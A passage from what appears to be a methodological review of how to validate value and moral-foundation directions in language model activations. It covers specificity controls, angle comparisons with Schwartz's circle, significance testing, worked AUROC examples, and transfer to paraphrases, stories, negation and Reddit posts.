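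The last control is a table of scores with a row for the texts of each value and a column for each direction. Yu and colleagues describe a version for moral foundations that uses Reddit posts. For each foundation and each direction, they compare the scores of posts labeled with that foundation to the scores of the other posts along that direction. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the scores in the other. If the care direction separates posts about loyalty or authority from the rest as well as it separates posts about care, it detects moral talk in general. Testing each direction only on its own value would not reveal this.

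### Six moral foundations in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson checked specificity by measuring the angles between directions, after training one probe for each of six moral foundations on 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a neutral twin. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three outcomes. If all six directions nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1, the model has one detector for moral content. If they are perpendicular, it has six unrelated detectors. If the cosines are positive but well below 1, the foundations are related but distinct, which Reblitz-Richardson calls integration.

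In OLMo-2 1B, the main model, the mean cosine between the foundation directions at layer 7 was 0.26. Pairs ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). Across layers 6 to 15, where the directions were most stable, the mean stayed between 0.23 and 0.27.

These numbers have a simple interpretation under idealised conditions. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a common part s and a part of its own, u, and that the own parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other and to s. Then every cosine equals

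‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖u‖²)

which is the common part's share of the squared length. A mean cosine of 0.26 means that roughly a quarter of each direction is common to all six foundations.

To test whether any six concepts would share that much, Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Each had 32 training pairs with its own neutral twins, and the same kind of probe. All six probes worked, reaching 100% accuracy at their best layer, but the mean cosine between the directions was only 0.013. The mean cosine between the moral directions was higher by 0.223, estimated by resampling the pairs, with a confidence interval from 0.202 to 0.244.

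In another control, replacing the twins of all six non-moral concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral statements raised their mean cosine to 0.53, which shows how much the contrast texts matter.

| Construction of the six directions | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | About 0 |
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
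| Non-moral concepts, one shared neutral set | 0.53 |

Value directions built against the same set of neutral sentences all contain the same subtracted average, which makes them more similar even if the concepts have nothing in common. If ten directions built this way all look similar, the similarity probably comes from the shared neutral sentences.

This also weakens one of the study's checks. In OLMo-2 7B, the directions that Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt from published vignettes had positive cosines with each other, with means from 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the size of these cosines to the small sample. But the directions shared a neutral baseline, and in the control a shared baseline produced a mean cosine of 0.53 even for concepts as unrelated as tense and topic. The positive cosines are therefore weak evidence of a common moral component.

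The comparison with 0.013 shows that the six foundations share a component, but not that the component is moral. We wouldn't expect tense, topic and grammaticality to resemble each other, whereas the foundations all belong to one category. A fairer comparison would use six related concepts from outside morality, such as six emotions or six kinds of sport. Reblitz-Richardson also didn't run a control that would separate morality from emotional charge, using emotional but non-moral sentences, each paired with a neutral version.

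Two other statistics in the study add no further support for the claim of integration. The six directions span five dimensions at every layer, but five is the maximum once their average is subtracted, and six random directions also span five. The first principal component explains 38% of the directions' variation, against 18% for random directions, but that figure follows almost exactly from the mean cosine. Reblitz-Richardson notes both points, and the claim rests on the positive cosines alone.

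With only 32 pairs per foundation, noise also affects the angles. Resampling the pairs lowered the mean cosine from 0.26 to 0.24, because random errors push cosines towards 0. Errors in the original sample presumably lowered it too, so the foundations are probably somewhat less distinct than 0.26 suggests. The mean cosine also depends on the estimator. At layer 0, it was 0.41 with difference in means and 0.22 with the probes.

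The study repeated the analysis in two other models. OLMo-2 7B gave mean cosines from 0.19 to 0.24. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parts, gave 0.22 to 0.29. All three models come from the same organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, and learned from similar text, so their results are not independent.

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the foundations without labels, using two standard methods to cluster OLMo-2 7B's activations on the moral sentences. The best match between clusters and foundations at any layer scored 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Probes can separate each foundation from neutral text almost perfectly, but the foundations are not the main way in which the activations differ. If the same is true of Schwartz's values, inspecting clusters of activations will not reveal them.

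A last experiment added random noise to the activations until the probes failed. The probes for all six foundations failed with less noise in the mixture-of-experts model, but mostly because its activations are smaller. When the noise was scaled to match activation size, the gap shrank from a factor of 2.3 to 1.2. No foundation was reliably more robust than the others.

### Moral dilemmas as a test of the directions

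If the care and authority directions represent care and authority, they should reappear in texts where the two conflict. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain. Each dilemma had a neutral twin, and a new probe for each pair of foundations learned to tell the dilemmas from their twins. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy at their best layers, but this figure is very rough because each probe was tested on only about four dilemmas and their twins.

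The study then measured how much of each dilemma direction lies in the plane spanned by its two foundation directions:

S = ‖projection of w onto the plane of w_A and w_B‖²

Here w is the dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, and w_A and w_B are the two foundation directions. S is 1 if w is a mixture of w_A and w_B, and 0 if it is unrelated to them. S averaged 0.118. It would be 0.001 for a random vector, but that is a weak baseline because all moral directions share a component. A better baseline is the planes of foundations that are not in the dilemma, for which S averaged 0.044. The dilemma's own foundations therefore account for 2.7 times as much of the direction as other foundations do.

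The 0.118 is inflated because it averages the highest value that each pair reached over 16 layers. The study took the 0.044 at the layer of that peak, not as a separate maximum. The difference remains when both figures are averaged over all layers (0.091 against 0.039). It also appears in the other two models, with 0.090 against 0.032 in OLMo-2 7B and 0.118 against 0.045 in OLMoE. The two foundations contribute almost equally. Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.273 against 0.196 for those that don't (p = 0.0001).

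This is the best evidence in the study that the directions are specific to their foundations, because the control uses probes for other moral foundations, built with the same procedure. Shared vocabulary could still explain part of the result. The same model wrote all the texts, and its dilemmas about care may mention patients and pain, as its single sentences about care do.

About 88% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this part represents the conflict itself, with the model holding both claims in tension before any judgment. But it could also come from style or noise. The dilemmas are short stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements, and the study's clustering separated the two, apparently by style. The dilemma probes also had only 16 training pairs each, and a noisy direction lies mostly outside any given plane whatever the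 model represents. The study's stability check may not rule out noise. The study reports 239 of the 240 dilemma directions as stable, meaning that their average bootstrap cosine was above 0.7, but noise alone gives about 0.71 for difference in means, so nearly any direction would pass if probes behave similarly.

### Comparing the layout with Schwartz's circle

A theory that says how values relate to each other offers another kind of check. A researcher can build a direction for every value and ask whether the angles between them match the theory. *Steering Geometry* did this with 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. It spaces them evenly around the circle, 18 degrees apart, and takes the expected similarity of two values to be the cosine of the angle between them. For two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, this is

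T = cos(18° × k)

The expected similarities for personal security are:

| Steps from personal security | Value | Angle | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Societal security | 18° | 0.95 |
| 2 | Tradition | 36° | 0.81 |
| 5 | Hedonism; humility | 90° | 0 |
| 7 | Self-direction in action | 126° | −0.59 |
| 8 | Self-direction in thought | 144° | −0.81 |
| 10 | Tolerance | 180° | −1 |

For each value, the researchers took 200 questions, each with an answer that expresses the value and one that doesn't, and used 90% of them to build the direction. They chose one layer (layer 15 for difference in means in Qwen3.5-9B). They then subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each, scaled the results to length 1, and computed the cosines for all 190 pairs of values. The main measure is the rank correlation between these cosines and the theory's. It is 1 if the pairs are in exactly the predicted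 order from most to least similar, and 0 if the order is unrelated.

The study compared several ways of getting a direction, including difference in means and Sparse Activation Steering, which selects features of a sparse autoencoder. Two other methods rotate the activation or move it along a curved path, and the study uses the average shift they cause as their direction. Three more ignore where the activations lie and search for a vector that makes the model prefer the answer expressing the value. The baseline, raw activations, is the plain average of activations over answers that express the value.

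| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning | Qwen3.5-9B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Curved path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Vectors optimised on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

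In Qwen3.5-9B, the vectors optimised on behaviour made the model choose the value's answer more often by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far below the 11.7 points for difference in means, yet their layout is unrelated to the theory. *Steering Geometry* explains that any vector that flips the answer solves the optimisation problem, whether or not it corresponds to how the model represents the value. A researcher who wants to know what a model represents should therefore not use such a vector, however well it steers. Noise also contributes, since an optimiser with many possible solutions may settle on a different one for each value.

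The correlation for difference in means rose with model size, from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion one, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Gemma 3. The comparison between model families is less certain because the paper gives two figures for difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 when it compares methods and 0.37 when it compares families. The higher figure would place Llama above Qwen3.5-9B and weaken the paper's claim that newer families follow the circle more closely.

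Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered the correlation for every method in Qwen3.5-9B. The paper calls this a drift in the geometry of values. The raw activations also lost much of their agreement with the circle, so the change is not limited to one way of extracting directions. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models.

### How strong the match with the circle is

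*Steering Geometry* reports extremely small p-values, such as 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the sparse features. They come from a standard test that treats the 190 pairs of values as independent observations. The pairs are not independent, because they are made from only 20 directions and each direction appears in 19 pairs. If the direction for tradition is inaccurate because its texts are mostly about religion, that affects all 19 cosines that involve it.

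Suppose, for example, that a model arranges the 20 values in two tight clusters of ten instead of a circle, with no order inside either cluster. If each cluster happens to cover one half of Schwartz's circle, the rank correlation with the theory is 0.55, higher than anything in the table. The standard test would give this a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. But there are 92,378 ways to split 20 values into two groups of ten, and ten of them cut the circle in half, so a random split would do so about once in 9,200 tries. The standard test therefore greatly understates how often chance would produce this correlation.

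The example also shows that a correlation of 0.5 doesn't establish a circle, because a single distinction, such as the one between looking after oneself and looking after others, could produce that correlation. To support the circle, a study would have to show that the values within each half are also in the right order.

A permutation test would correct the p-values. The researcher keeps the 20 directions fixed, shuffles the names of the values among them 10,000 times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the observed one. The strongest results would very probably remain significant, but the baseline of 0.22, for which the paper reports p = 0.002, and the 0.24 for difference in means after instruction tuning might not.

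A permutation test doesn't show why the layout matches. Neighbouring values may share texts, because one argument can carry several labels. The study's check with single-label examples only partly addresses this, since some values had too few of them and only about half of the subset is really single-label. Even with this partial check, the correlation for difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper notes that the raw activations lost agreement too and attributes part of the drop to the changed sample. But raw activations come from the same texts, so they would also lose agreement if shared texts had created the layout.

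A baseline without a language model would help here. One can count the words in each value's texts, subtract the counts for the contrast texts, and compute the same 190 cosines from the differences. If word counts alone reached a correlation of 0.4, most of the match would come from the texts rather than the model.

### Where the theory and the directions disagree

ConVA compares its ten value directions at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Values in the same wider group of Schwartz's theory tended to have similar directions, as the theory predicts. But some opposed values also had similar directions, such as security and self-direction. On the evenly spaced circle, the cosine between the directions for these two values should be between −0.59 and −0.95, depending on which kinds of security and self-direction are compared. ConVA concludes that language models don't reproduce the human system of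 values and hold some conflicting understandings of it.

The contrast texts make this result more surprising. Those for security partly expressed self-direction, so subtracting them should push the two directions apart.

A component common to all ten directions may explain why ConVA's layout disagrees with the theory. All ten prompts suggested ending each text with a clear demonstration of the value and a satisfying conclusion, so the classifier for every value could have learned something about satisfying conclusions. ConVA compared the classifier weights without removing any common component, while *Steering Geometry* removes it by subtracting the average direction first, so the two layouts are not directly comparable. Subtracting the average from ConVA's directions takes a few lines of code. If security and self-direction were still more similar than most pairs afterwards, the disagreement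 with the theory would be worth pursuing.

The dispute about moral foundations concerns a simpler prediction, that if a model follows the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations, directions within a group should be more alike than directions from different groups. *Steering Geometry* reports this pattern. It built directions for six foundations from 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts, then subtracted the average cosine between groups from the average within groups. For difference in means, this gap was 0.10 in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was below 0.002 for raw activations and ranged from −0.03 to 0.03 for vectors optimised on behaviour.

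Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the grouping at any layer of the three OLMo models. The published cosines for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B average about 0.265 within the groups and 0.26 between them. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, were the most consistent pairing. They fell in the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable.

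The test behind this result could not have reached significance even if the grouping were perfect. It compares the predicted division with every other way of splitting six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten splits in total, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson therefore claims only an absence of evidence. Still, the observed p-values in OLMo-2 1B were between 0.40 and 0.80, so the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. A strong grouping would probably have ranked higher.

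*Steering Geometry* gives no p-value for its separation, and a permutation test would have nearly the same problem. The paper uses a revised version of the theory with two individualizing foundations (care and equality) and four binding ones (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Six foundations can be split into two and four in 15 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. The within-group average also covers only seven pairs, so one pair with a cosine 0.7 above the others would be enough to produce the whole difference of 0.10.

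The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They used different models and texts, and they grouped the foundations differently. The OLMo study counts fairness and liberty as individualizing, while the revised theory puts proportionality, one half of the old fairness foundation, with the binding foundations. A decisive test needs more concepts. Eight directions can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. One could get more concepts by dividing foundations into narrower ones, such as physical and emotional harm.

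### What a mismatch counts against

When the directions and the theory disagree, the problem may be in the directions, the data or the theory, and the angles alone don't show which.

Problems with the directions are the easiest to find. If the cosine between security and self-direction changes a lot when the researcher resamples the texts, moves to a neighbouring layer or replaces the probe with difference in means, the researcher should not interpret it. The researcher can then check the data by rebuilding both directions from texts by other authors and counting how often annotators assigned both labels to the same text. An argument for leaving a violent partner appeals to both safety and independence, and a collection full of such arguments would make the two directions similar even if the model distinguishes the two values.

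A mismatch is evidence about the theory only if it survives these checks, and even then the evidence is indirect. Schwartz's circle summarises trade-offs in what people prioritise. For example, someone who rates security as very important tends to rate stimulation as less important. A language model, however, learns from texts, and texts that express opposed values may resemble each other because they concern the same decisions. Expecting conflicting motives to have opposite directions in activation space therefore requires an extra assumption. The security and self-direction result could refute that assumption without counting against the theory as an account of people.

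The evenly spaced circle assumes that neighbouring values are exactly 18 degrees apart, which is not part of Schwartz's theory. Even spacing places tolerance directly opposite personal security, although in the theory's main oppositions security conflicts with openness to change. *Steering Geometry* acknowledges that surveys of people recover the circle only approximately, so a better standard than a perfect correlation would be the correlation between human data and the same 190 expected values. If people's questionnaire answers reach only 0.6, a model that reaches 0.5 is doing nearly as well as it could.

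A match with the circle needs the same scrutiny, because the layout tests all 20 directions together and the correlation can be good even if a few directions are bad. A study of security should check the 19 cosines that involve security and how the security direction scores texts about self-direction. A direction specific to security should score those texts low, whether or not the circle is right.

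## Testing paraphrases, new situations and other languages

A security direction may separate held-out statements well and not respond to fear, praise or other values, yet still fail on other kinds of text. The held-out statements usually come from the same source as the statements that produced the direction, and express the value in the same way. Before using the direction on letters, news reports or a chatbot's replies, a researcher can score texts that differ more and more from the original statements and see where the direction stops working.

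### A test plan of rising difficulty

The tests in the table are for a direction that comes from plain statements such as "It is important to live in a safe place." They run roughly from easy to hard, though the order may differ between models.

| Test | Text that expresses security | Contrast text |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded statement | Living somewhere safe matters a great deal. | Living somewhere sunny matters a great deal. |
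| No name or synonym | Nobody should have to lie awake listening for footsteps. | Nobody should have to lie awake listening to a piano. |
| Act | Ilse took the longer road home because it had street lamps. | Ilse took the longer road home because it had chestnut trees. |
| Negated statement | A town must not let its streets become dangerous. | A town need not keep its streets safe. |
| Reported speech | The mayor said that safety could wait, and she was wrong. | The mayor said that safety came first, and she was wrong. |
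| Other genre (forum post) | sold the motorbike when the twins were born, no regrets | sold the motorbike when the new one came, no regrets |
| Other language | Ilse nahm den längeren Heimweg, weil dort Laternen standen. | Ilse nahm den längeren Heimweg, weil dort Kastanien standen. |
| Model's own reply | Rent the flat with the solid front door. | Rent the flat with the big kitchen. |

The direction, its layer and the rule for choosing tokens must stay the same in every test. If the researcher switches to a layer because it does better on forum posts, those posts have become validation texts, and the study needs new ones for testing. The contrast texts must match the kind of text being tested. Forum posts that express security should be compared with other forum posts, because comparing them with textbook sentences would partly measure the difference between forums and textbooks.

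Every row should include a word-based baseline beside the direction. The word-count classifier from the specificity control will do, if it is trained on the same statements as the direction and then also kept fixed. However, it can't connect "lock" with "safe" unless both words occur in those statements. A stronger baseline averages the model's token vectors from before the first layer, where related words already have similar vectors, and computes a difference in means from those averages. For texts in another language, the researcher can translate them into English for the word-count classifier. Otherwise its vocabulary contains almost none of the words, so it scores about 0.5 and the direction looks better than it is.

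### Working out an AUROC by hand

To compute an AUROC, compare every expressing text with every contrast text and count a tie as half a win:

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (expressing texts × contrast texts)

Suppose that three reworded statements of security have projection scores of 5, 4 and 2, and three contrast statements have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Pairing each security statement with each contrast statement gives 9 pairs. The 5 and the 4 are higher than all three contrast scores, and the 2 is higher than the 1 and the 0 but lower than the 3. The security statement has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the direction's AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

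The researcher then scores three acts described without naming the value. They get 3, 2 and 1, and the contrast acts get 2.5, 1.5 and 0. The 3 is higher than all three contrast scores, the 2 is higher than two of them and the 1 is higher than one, so the value act scores higher in 6 of the 9 pairs, or 0.67.

Suppose the baseline counts words such as "safe" and "protect". In the reworded statements, it finds 2, 1 and 1 such words in the expressing texts and 1, 0 and 0 in the contrast texts. The expressing text with 2 scores higher than all three contrast texts, and each expressing text with 1 scores higher than two and ties with the third. Ties count as half, so the baseline also gets 8 of 9. In the acts, it finds none of these words, so every pair is a tie and it gets 0.5.

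| Test | Direction | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded statements | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unnamed acts | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The second row, unlike the first, gives some reason to think that the direction reflects more than vocabulary, even though the direction does worse there.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A cut-off of 3.5, chosen on the reworded statements, would sort five of those six texts correctly. None of the acts scores above 3.5, so the same cut-off would miss every act that expresses security. A study meant to label new texts should therefore report both the AUROC and how well the old cut-off works on those texts.

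Three texts per side are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for a reliable measurement. By the usual approximation, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.67 is about 0.24 with three texts per side, 0.05 with 50 and 0.03 with 200. With 50 texts per side, a score of 0.67 is clearly above chance, but its lead over a baseline score of 0.60 could be sampling error.

### A fixed direction and a newly built one

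Paraphrases are the mildest test, and studies use them in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to score paraphrases of held-out statements with the original direction. The other is to build a new direction from paraphrases and compare it with the original.

*Steering Geometry* rebuilt its directions from paraphrased questions and answers. The table shows each method's rank correlation with Schwartz's circle before and after paraphrasing.

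| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, original texts | Qwen3.5-9B, paraphrases | Llama-3.1-8B, original texts | Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Curved path | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Vectors optimised on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

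The difference-in-means layout held up in both Llama and Qwen. The correlation for the curved-path method in Qwen rose by 0.16, so rewording alone can change some of these correlations considerably.

The match in layout doesn't show whether the original directions work on the paraphrases, because the layout depends only on the angles between directions. Suppose that activations have four entries and the original directions for security and tradition are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). If the paraphrases gave (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the two values would again be at right angles and the layout would be identical. But the original security direction would be useless on the security paraphrases, because they would differ from their contrasts only in the third entry. Real paraphrases probably produce activations much closer to the originals than this. A team that has both sets of directions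 could check this easily by taking the cosine similarity between the two versions of each value's direction and then scoring the paraphrases with the original one.

The two checks answer different questions too. Let v be the fixed direction, scaled to length 1, and δ the difference in means on the new texts. The average gap between expressing and contrast scores on the new texts is

v · δ = ‖δ‖ cos(v, δ)

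and if the scores in each set are bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, the AUROC is about Φ(v · δ / (σ√2)), by the formula already used for text lengths. With ‖δ‖ = 10 and σ = 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives an AUROC above 0.99, a cosine of 0.3 still gives 0.86, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.64. A fixed direction can therefore work reasonably well on new texts even when a direction built from them points somewhere quite different. The cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 that Reblitz-Richardson found between directions from two sources of moral texts are compatible with either success or failure on the new source. Only scoring the texts would settle it.

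### From explanations to stories

The next tests remove the value's vocabulary and replace general statements with events. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *BACH-V*, using six open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen3, two of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. The list draws on several taxonomies and isn't Schwartz's. Many people would call satiety and rest needs rather than values.

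For each value, they prepared the training data and the probe as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences of about 30 words about the value and 400 sentences with no connection to it.
2. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words. These 800 explanations were the training and validation texts.
3. GPT-4o rated every word of each explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brings the value to mind in that context.
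4. A linear probe learned to predict the ratings from the activation for each token.

The paper is inconsistent about the second step. According to the main text, GPT-4o wrote the explanations, but the appendix describes each of the six models explaining the sentences itself and includes an example by Qwen3-8B.

The probe's prediction for a token with activation x is

ŷ = max(0, w · x + b)

and training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The activations are the output of each layer's neurons and not the whole residual stream. Unlike a probe that sorts whole texts into two classes, this one learns from thousands of individual words. A text's score is the average of ŷ over its tokens. The team used 720 explanations per value for training and the other 80 to choose the layer whose predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's ratings. They describe a peak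 in the middle layers, though the layers they used for probing ranged from 8 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

They then applied the fixed probes to three kinds of text:

- **Abstract explanations** from the held-out part of the training data.
- **Event narratives**, between 800 and 1,700 per model. Some are stories by GPT-4o, and others are passages from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN that the team filtered for relevance to a value.
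- **Decision reasoning**, which the models under study wrote themselves.

For each kind of text, the study scored every value's texts with every probe and arranged the averages in a ten-by-ten grid. If the probes are specific, courage stories should average higher on the courage probe than on any other. To summarise a grid, the study subtracts the highest average among the other nine probes from the matched probe's average, then divides by the matched average. If courage stories average 1.2 on the courage probe and 0.9 on the next-best probe, the result is (1.2 − 0.9)/1.2 = 0.25.

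Matched probes scored higher than mismatched ones for all three kinds of text, and Zhang and colleagues report that the difference was significant in all six models. They also had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the event narratives for each value, and report that these ratings agreed closely with the probes' scores. In a separate experiment, steering the models with the same probes shifted their judgments about events and decisions but not about abstract explanations.

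The held-out explanations are a weak test because they were also used to choose the layer. The narratives are the more important test, and the paper interprets success on them as evidence of a link between abstract concepts and concrete events.

### Whether the narratives rule out vocabulary

The prompt for the training sentences required GPT-4o to name the value in every sentence about it. The other 400 sentences had to be entirely unrelated to the value, and the paper's example describes children playing by a pond in the evening sun. A probe could separate the explanations of these two groups by detecting the name and the words that usually accompany it. The word ratings make this more likely, since "patriotism" is the only word rated 6 in the paper's example of a rated explanation.

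The probe might also have learned to tell abstract explanation from descriptions of scenery. This shortcut is less of a problem than relying on value-specific vocabulary, which could produce the pattern in the grid. A probe that detected abstract explanation would respond to explanations of every value, so it couldn't produce that pattern.

The narratives would answer the objection if they avoided that vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues set themselves this standard when they introduced the idea. Their example of curiosity is a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they find in an attic, and they point out that the word "curiosity" never appears. But the prompt for the test stories has no rule against naming the value. It specifies stories whose relation to the value is ambiguous, so that a reader might answer either way. This makes the stories harder in a different way.

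The appendix prints ten such stories, one for each value, as examples for the steering experiment, and two of them contain the value's name. The courage story describes a scientist's persistence as "sustained not by courage, but by a towering, unshakeable ego". The rest story says a power grid under strain is not "at rest", using a different sense of the word. A probe that gave these two stories high scores would probably be reacting to the word. The other eight stories don't name their value, though some contain closely related words, such as "teamwork" for cooperation and "soldiers" for patriotism.

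A few such stories could be enough to produce the published pattern. In an invented example, one courage story in five contains the word "courage" and scores 2.4 with the courage probe, while the other four score 0.9. The average is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.2. If the next-best probe averages 0.9 on all the stories, the summary measure is 0.25, as in the calculation above, even though the courage probe does no better than the other probe on stories without the word. A single word may matter less in a long story because the study averages over all tokens. But the activations for later tokens also contain information about earlier words, so the word can affect the scores for those tokens too.

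The decision-reasoning texts have a bigger problem. The team produced them by giving each model a story and asking it to analyse the story only from the perspective of human values. A model that follows this instruction will often name the value, so these texts are abstract explanations again. If the models also wrote their own training explanations, as the appendix describes, the same model wrote both the training and test texts, in the same genre.

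The narratives make it unlikely that the probes respond only to the value's name, since most of the printed stories don't contain it and outside raters agreed with the scores. They don't show how much of the result comes from related words. One could test this by removing every narrative that contains the value's name or a close synonym, computing the AUROC for the rest, and comparing it with the word-count classifier's score on the same texts. The paper reports only average scores, so readers can't run this test from the paper alone.

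### Negation and reported speech

Even a short change in phrasing, such as adding a negation, can make a direction fail. This has happened with directions for truth, which is a warning for work on human values because truth has clearer labels than any of them. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did not carry over to negated statements. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. In the models they studied, true and false statements differ along two directions. One separates them the same way whatever the phrasing, while the other reverses their order when the statement contains a negation.

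Small numbers show what goes wrong. Let the first entry of an activation stand for the stable direction and the second for the one that reverses:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Difference in means on the affirmative statements gives the direction (2, 2), which perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones. On the negated statements, this direction gives every text a score of 0, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. If the second direction is twice as strong, the difference in means becomes (2, 4), and the negated true statements score below the negated false ones, for an AUROC of 0. Building the direction from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves this, because the second entry cancels and leaves (2, 0).

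A value direction could fail in the same way if all its building statements are affirmative. Negation is more complicated for values, however, because the word "not" doesn't reliably reverse a value. "A town must not let its streets become dangerous" favours security, and "A town need not keep its streets safe" plays it down. The test should therefore cross negation with the value, with as many expressing texts as contrast texts in both phrasings:

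| | Expresses security | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | A town must keep its streets safe. | A town can live with dangerous streets. |
| Negated | A town must not let its streets become dangerous. | A town need not keep its streets safe. |

A baseline that checks for the word "safe" ranks the affirmative pair correctly, reverses the negated pair, and ties on the two pairs that mix an affirmative sentence with a negated one, for an AUROC of 0.5. A direction that scores well above 0.5 on many such sets must reflect more than the presence of the word.

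Reported speech needs the same crossing, because a speaker can praise or dismiss security and the author can agree or disagree with the speaker. If texts are labelled by the author's view, "The mayor said that safety came first, and she was wrong" is a contrast text, although most of its words favour safety. An average over all tokens may barely reflect the last few words, so it could give very different results from the last token alone on these texts, even if the two methods agree on simple statements.

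### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Changing the genre changes many things at once, including length, grammar, tone and the way people bring up the value. Yu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale than most by applying their vignette directions to Reddit posts. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation and model, they projected the posts onto the direction that separates the foundation from breaches of convention. They then compared the projections of posts that annotators had labelled with the foundation to those of non-moral posts.

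They found a separation before instruction tuning in all 35 combinations of foundation and model, and conclude that the models acquire distinct representations of the foundations simply from learning to predict text. The separation was modest, with median AUROCs over the seven models ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Qwen2.5-7B did best, averaging 0.66 over the five foundations.

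Even these figures are probably too high. Yu and colleagues reported each foundation at the layer that best separated the posts, and considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher than the baseline posts. Excluding all other layers almost rules out an AUROC below 0.5.

Some models had many discarded layers. In Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, the labelled posts scored below the baseline at 33% of layers, averaged over the five foundations. The share was 25% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and after instruction tuning the shares were 4% and 3%. Choosing a layer of the untuned 8-billion-parameter model without checking the posts would therefore give about a one-in-three chance of a direction that points the wrong way. The median AUROCs are for untuned models. Instruction tuning increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but reduced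 it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, so a transfer result for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the other.

Some distinctions between foundations were even weaker. When the study scored posts along directions that contrast two foundations, the scores for loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Even at the best layer, the gap between them was 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.52 to 0.58. Sanctity was separable from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B after tuning, its gap to authority was 0.82 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.72.

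Several things could explain the weak transfer. The vignettes are brief scenes of wrongdoing, while people on Reddit argue, complain and defend themselves, often at greater length. The study represents each post by the activation at its last token, which may come long after the moral point. The baseline also changed, because the directions contrast moral wrongs with breaches of convention, and ordinary non-moral posts rarely involve such breaches. Poor labels are a less likely cause because the study selected its posts strictly.

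The researcher could narrow this down by building a new direction from half of the posts and using it to score the other half. If the new direction reaches 0.9 and the vignette direction only 0.6, the model's activations do contain the information, and the vignette direction misses most of it. If the new direction also stays near 0.6, the problem is in the posts, their labels or the choice of token, and better vignettes won't help.

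### Other languages

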